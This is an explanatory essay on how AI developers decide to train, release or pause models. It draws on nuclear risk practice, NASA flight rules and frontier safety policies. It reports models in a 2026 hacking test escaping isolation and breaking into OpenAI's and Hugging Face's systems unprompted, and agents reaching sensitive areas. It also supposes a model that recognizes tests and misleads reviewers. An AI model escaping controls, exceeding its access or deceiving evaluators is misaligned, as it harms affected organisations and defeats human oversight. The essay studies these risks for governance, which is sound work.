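Nobody can prove that a model is safe, so a company that demanded proof would never release one. Safety engineers have the same problem with nuclear plants, so they ask whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". In Britain, whoever runs a dangerous plant must keep reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. The risk owner then records the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it.

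Feakins and colleagues suggest the same principle for AI. They note that ordinary risk assessment runs into difficulty if there is even a tiny chance of human extinction, since the loss then looks infinite, and they think the principle eases this difficulty. It does so only if people put some limit on the loss, because no precaution can be out of proportion to an infinite loss.

A more practical difficulty is that developers can't yet show what they would need to show. A company would need centuries of experience to show that the risk per release is below 0.1 percent, and the target in the early sketch is far stricter. Drawing on experience in other industries, Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioral tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the system's inner workings. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make an adequate case for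 much more dangerous models.

A strict burden of proof could amount to a ban on those models until research makes it possible to meet. That may be right for weights that nobody can recall. A lighter burden makes sense for a service that a company can switch off in an hour, as long as the company can show that it would notice trouble in time. A burden that nobody can meet also tempts people to claim falsely that they have met it.

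Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The operator of a nuclear plant may accept some remaining risk, but a regulator has to approve its safety case before it gets a license. AI companies lack this outside check, and when their executives accept a risk, they do so largely on behalf of people who have never seen the argument for accepting it.

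## Rules set in advance and the right to stop at AI developers

Whoever accepts the remaining risk of a release can do much of the thinking long before the release is due. An advance rule states what people will do if a particular condition arises. The organization can work out the rule slowly, with all its experts, before it is under pressure to decide. People on the spot then have the easier job of noticing that the condition has arisen.

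### NASA's flight rules

The best-known rules set in advance are NASA's flight rules, which go back to the Mercury flights of the early 1960s. Before a mission, engineers, flight controllers and astronauts go through the failures they can imagine and agree on a response to each. They write down the response, usually with the reason for it, so that controllers don't have to debate it while a spacecraft is in trouble.

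Flight controllers used a rule set in advance to decide whether to continue the Apollo 11 landing. In a simulation about two weeks before the launch, guidance officer Steve Bales saw a computer alarm he didn't recognize and called off the landing. The instructors told him afterwards that he should have continued. Flight director Gene Kranz then had the team work out how to respond to every such alarm, and Jack Garman, a 24-year-old engineer, kept a handwritten list of the answers. On July 20, 1969, the lunar module's computer showed alarm 1202 during the descent. Garman knew from the list that the landing could continue as long as the alarm didn't keep recurring. He told Bales, Bales told Kranz, and the descent continued.

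Garman's list let the team decide quickly during the descent by relying on work they had done beforehand. Between the simulation and the landing, they had time to study how the computer behaved, which nobody could have done in the few seconds available later. Kranz also didn't have to decide on the spot how far to trust a junior engineer's opinion of a strange alarm. Emergency drills on aircraft carriers work in much the same way.

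A good advance rule needs a condition that people can check quickly, an action, and someone responsible for taking it. It also needs some control over waivers. NASA lacked this control over its 1985 O-ring constraint, which one manager could both impose and repeatedly waive.

Rules also cover only the situations their writers thought of. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written flying guidelines "the book of historical errors", which prevents known mistakes but gives little guidance on how to do the job well. A missing rule can even look like permission, as the lack of a temperature rule for the O-rings did on the night before Challenger's last flight.

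AI developers have few past errors on record, and their technology keeps behaving in ways they don't expect. A list of specific faults, like Garman's, would soon be out of date, so developers probably need broader rules, such as one that stops a training run whenever the people watching it can't explain an alarm within a set time.

### Who decides at three AI developers

AI companies have published most of their advance rules in frontier safety policies, which list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

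Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or release. They must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a sensible precaution because that argument is especially convenient for the company.

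Under OpenAI's main policy, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels of capability that require safeguards. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development.

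A corporate governance body approves Google DeepMind's releases. In February 2025, the company gave three internal councils as examples of this body, including its AGI Safety Council, but did not say which would decide a particular case. The company's procedure begins when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, after someone has decided to train it.

The same gap appears in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing models, but the policy has no separate checkpoint for starting a training run. OpenAI's framework, a May 2026 document aimed at American and European legal requirements, covers models that OpenAI has released and some that it uses internally.

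OpenAI partly filled the gap on September 28, 2026, with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats a full safety case as a long-term aim. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team running the training writes the safety argument, someone from another team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

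These guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover the start of pretraining. OpenAI described them as early guidelines that it was still putting into practice.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training and release | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; in some cases also the board or the trust |
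| OpenAI: release | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning | Training team, answered by a dissent report | Senior reviewers | Any one of the senior reviewers |
| Google DeepMind: release and large-scale internal use | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body |

At all three companies, specialists advise, but the decision belongs to senior people rather than to whoever knows most about the model. The veto held by OpenAI's head of safety is closest to the powers that radiation protection staff had at Diablo Canyon, although those staff were ordinary specialists, not executives.

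### What happens when something goes wrong

These documents mostly cover planned decisions. Anthropic promised in its May 2025 policy to develop internal safety procedures for incidents, but the July 2026 version contains no such promise. The company may well keep its incident procedures elsewhere. It needs them because a Risk Report every few months is too infrequent to guide the response when a model is breaking into someone's computers.

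OpenAI has published more about incidents, largely because it had a bad one in July 2026, while testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

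OpenAI responded by immediately pausing the frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work more slowly, item by item, to decide what could safely resume.

The company also set a rule for future alarms. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the nearest thing at an AI company to a flight rule. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it works for alarms that nobody predicted, because the condition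 for pausing is that people can't explain what they are seeing.

The rule has weaknesses. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects the activity, so a run could continue for an hour before anyone has to pause it. A model that is good at hacking could do a lot in an hour. The wording "expected to" is also weaker than "must". Tired people who have dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

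OpenAI has since added some automatic stops. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. 卜 adds that discovering a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, should immediately trigger a plan to pause all training that depends on that case. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers incident response separately from safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

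### A rule that held in August 2026

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of any frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

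OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain. Three weeks later, on September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. A company looking for a way around its own rule could have spent those weeks arguing about the test results.

It is hard to tell how much the rule contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier would have given the company good reason to do so even without a policy, although OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The rule required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which left the hardest decisions to OpenAI's leaders, who still had to judge what was sufficient and when to resume.

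OpenAI paused again in September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its newest model after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that much of the framework dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical.

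### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, set out levels of AI ability and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, and dropped that promise.

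Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier, which might make the world more dangerous. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that helps to speed up AI progress dramatically. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every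 rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

Critics think Anthropic has abandoned its most important promise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organizers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

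The critics have a good point about timing. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so when it made the promise it could have foreseen the problem it later gave as its reason for changing it. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and competition is what makes it hard. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research. There is no public evidence that this led to the change, and Anthropic published the kind of risk report it had promised for that case. But it still has questions to answer about the timing, as would a flight director who rewrote a rule as the spacecraft approached its limit.

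A similar but smaller case occurred in May 2025, when Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it activated that standard for a new model. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model barely affected the risk in question. This may be correct, but the explanation would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it a year earlier.

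A company that could never correct its rules would end up following bad ones, and some of Anthropic's changes were plainly improvements. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In 2024 Anthropic also stopped naming the exact tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers.

A waiting period would keep most of that flexibility. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, in consultation with the trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If changes that weaken a rule applied only after six months, or only to models whose training hadn't begun, Anthropic could still learn from experience, but it couldn't relax a rule to suit a model that was waiting for approval.

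The argument about competitors is harder to answer. Suppose every developer promises only to be as careful as its rivals. They have no reason to stop being careful if they all start out that way and can see that the others are, but nobody has to slow down if they all start out careless or can't tell what the others are doing. Anthropic's conditional promises could therefore support a safe industry once it exists but would do little to create one. A company that paused alone might create one by setting an example, or it might just fall behind.

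### Proposals for limits that rivals would share

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the plan, under which the limits would rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and as human capabilities grew. Before going beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

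An agreed limit would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since each company would know what its rivals had to do. It would also be harder for one company to change the limit without the others noticing. But a rule set in advance needs a condition that people can check, and the proposal doesn't have one yet.

The suggested measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which underlies the loss figures OpenAI had published earlier that month. In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan supplied Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

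A fixed computing threshold can quickly go out of date. California's frontier AI law defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. According to Kaplan's figures, Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold probably seemed reasonable when only the most advanced models were expected to cross it.

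Perplexity could still be useful as one of several triggers. A rule requiring a pause for tests whenever any of four or five measures jumped would be harder to game than a rule based on one number, and a false alarm would cause only a delay while the tests were run. Kaplan's objections are much stronger against using perplexity to decide that a model is safe.

Companies may also need outsiders to enforce the limits. OpenAI's October policy paper calls for government action as well as agreement among developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are good enough. Until then, the companies would judge whether their rivals had passed, and each would have a commercial reason to be strict with the others and lenient with itself.

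Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

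The report doesn't establish how many employees hold these views or how many of them work on the models in question. A worried employee at Anthropic can anonymously report that the company is breaking its policy, and the company promises to investigate and to protect the employee from retaliation. An employee who thinks the policy itself allows something dangerous has no violation to report, but can comment on the Risk Report. Those comments will reach the chief executive and the board, but they don't stop anything.

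### A right to stop without a right to launch

AI developers could give such employees a right to stop, like the sailor's on a flight deck. The employees could halt or hold an activity but not order it to go ahead. This would avoid the main difficulty with letting experts decide, because a person can spot a reason to stop without weighing everything else that bears on a launch.

Giving several people the right to stop a launch catches more hazards but also blocks more safe launches. Suppose five reviewers each have this right and their errors are independent. If each raises a false alarm on 5 percent of safe launches, together they stop about 23 percent of safe launches (1 − 0.95^5). If each misses a real hazard 40 percent of the time, all five miss it only about 1 percent of the time (0.4^5).

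That second figure assumes their mistakes are independent, and in an AI company they probably aren't. The reviewers may all rely on the same tests, and a model that recognizes those tests could mislead all of them. Suppose all the reviewers miss one hazard in five for a reason like this, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each still misses 40 percent overall, as before, but the share that all five miss is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25^5, or about 20 percent.

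| Reviewers who can stop a launch | Safe launches stopped | Hazards all miss, independent mistakes | Hazards all miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% | 21% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.01% | 20% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, going from three to ten of them adds many false alarms and catches almost no more hazards. If one launch in fifty had a serious hazard, a company with five reviewers would think its chance of launching a dangerous model was about 1 in 5,000, when it was really 1 in 250. The company would do better to replace some reviewers with people who use different evidence, such as researchers who study the model's internal workings or outsiders who design their own tests. People on a flight deck already have different evidence because they stand in different places.

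False alarms also cause longer delays before a release than on a flight deck, where a mistaken halt takes a few minutes. A company that releases a model every seven weeks has about 7.4 launches a year, so five reviewers would wrongly stop 1.7 of them. The company would lose about five weeks a year if each stop took three weeks to clear, or between three and four days if each took two days.

The length of a stop also affects how people use it. A tester who knows that an objection will hold up hundreds of colleagues for three weeks may wait until the evidence is very strong. Suppose this caution reduced each reviewer's false alarms to 1 percent but raised the share of hazards each one missed to 70 percent. Even if their mistakes were independent, the five together would miss 17 percent of hazards instead of 1 percent. Managers might be pleased, since only 5 percent of safe launches would be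 stopped, and they would have no easy way of seeing which hazards the reviewers had missed.

One objection is that stopping isn't always the safe choice. An aircraft low on fuel has to land, and a company that switches off a model may leave hospitals without a tool they depend on or security teams without help during an attack. This is a good reason to exclude some emergency measures, such as urgent fixes to a running service, from the right to stop. The objection is much weaker before a new release, because people can keep using the previous model.

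The right to stop can also turn into the right to decide, because a reviewer who could block every release indefinitely would in effect set the company's risk threshold. The reviewer could also withhold approval until the company made changes unrelated to safety. This rarely arises on a flight deck, where a superior can look at the problem and resume flying within minutes. An AI company that adopts a right to stop therefore needs some way for a stop to end.

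### Three ways for a stop to end

With an absolute veto, a stop ends only when the person who called it agrees. OpenAI's September guidelines give this power to each senior reviewer of a reinforcement learning run. An absolute veto offers the most protection against a chief executive in a hurry, but that protection depends on who holds the veto. Thiokol's managers, for example, gave up theirs over Challenger's launch. At OpenAI, the senior research leaders who hold a veto are also responsible for the runs they review. The company counts safety in their performance reviews to give them a reason to use the veto. An executive choosing the next head of safety would also have a reason to prefer someone agreeable.

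A hold that expires causes less delay, so a company can let many more people impose one. If any tester could delay a release for five working days, 1.7 false alarms a year would add less than two weeks of delay. But a manager can wait for the hold to expire, and some problems take longer than a week to investigate. NASA's managers could have outlasted such a hold during Columbia's flight by continuing to refuse the photographs. The hold period should therefore start only once the tester has the means to resolve the doubt.

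A company could instead let a named executive lift the hold, but only by giving written reasons. Someone accountable would still make the decision, and a false alarm might cause only a day's delay. The reasons would go to the board and to the person who raised the objection, and the company could later check whether they were sound. Under this rule, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain why the testers' unease didn't matter before releasing the 2025 ChatGPT update. An executive determined to launch could still give weak reasons and go ahead, so the rule works only if someone with power over that executive reads them.

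| | Absolute veto | Hold that expires | Hold lifted with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have it | A few people independent of the launch | Any tester | Any tester |
| Likely cost of a false alarm | Weeks, or the whole release | Several days | A day or more |
| How it fails | The holder gives in or never uses it | Managers wait it out | The executive gives poor reasons |

A company can use more than one of these. A tester's hold could last five days, after which a named executive would have to extend or lift it in writing. An absolute veto makes more sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, and its holder should not report to the people who want the release. OpenAI's procedure already includes part of this, since it requires the training team to respond to the dissent report. Anthropic sends internal criticism of its Risk Reports to the decision-makers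 and then to the board, but its policy doesn't require anyone to respond.

Companies would also have to treat mistaken stops as a normal part of the work, as the Navy does. They could check whether they have managed this by counting stops. If five reviewers raised false alarms as often as in the example, the chance of two years passing without a single stop would be only about 2 percent. A company that went that long without one might have exceptionally accurate reviewers, but it should first find out whether they are afraid to object.
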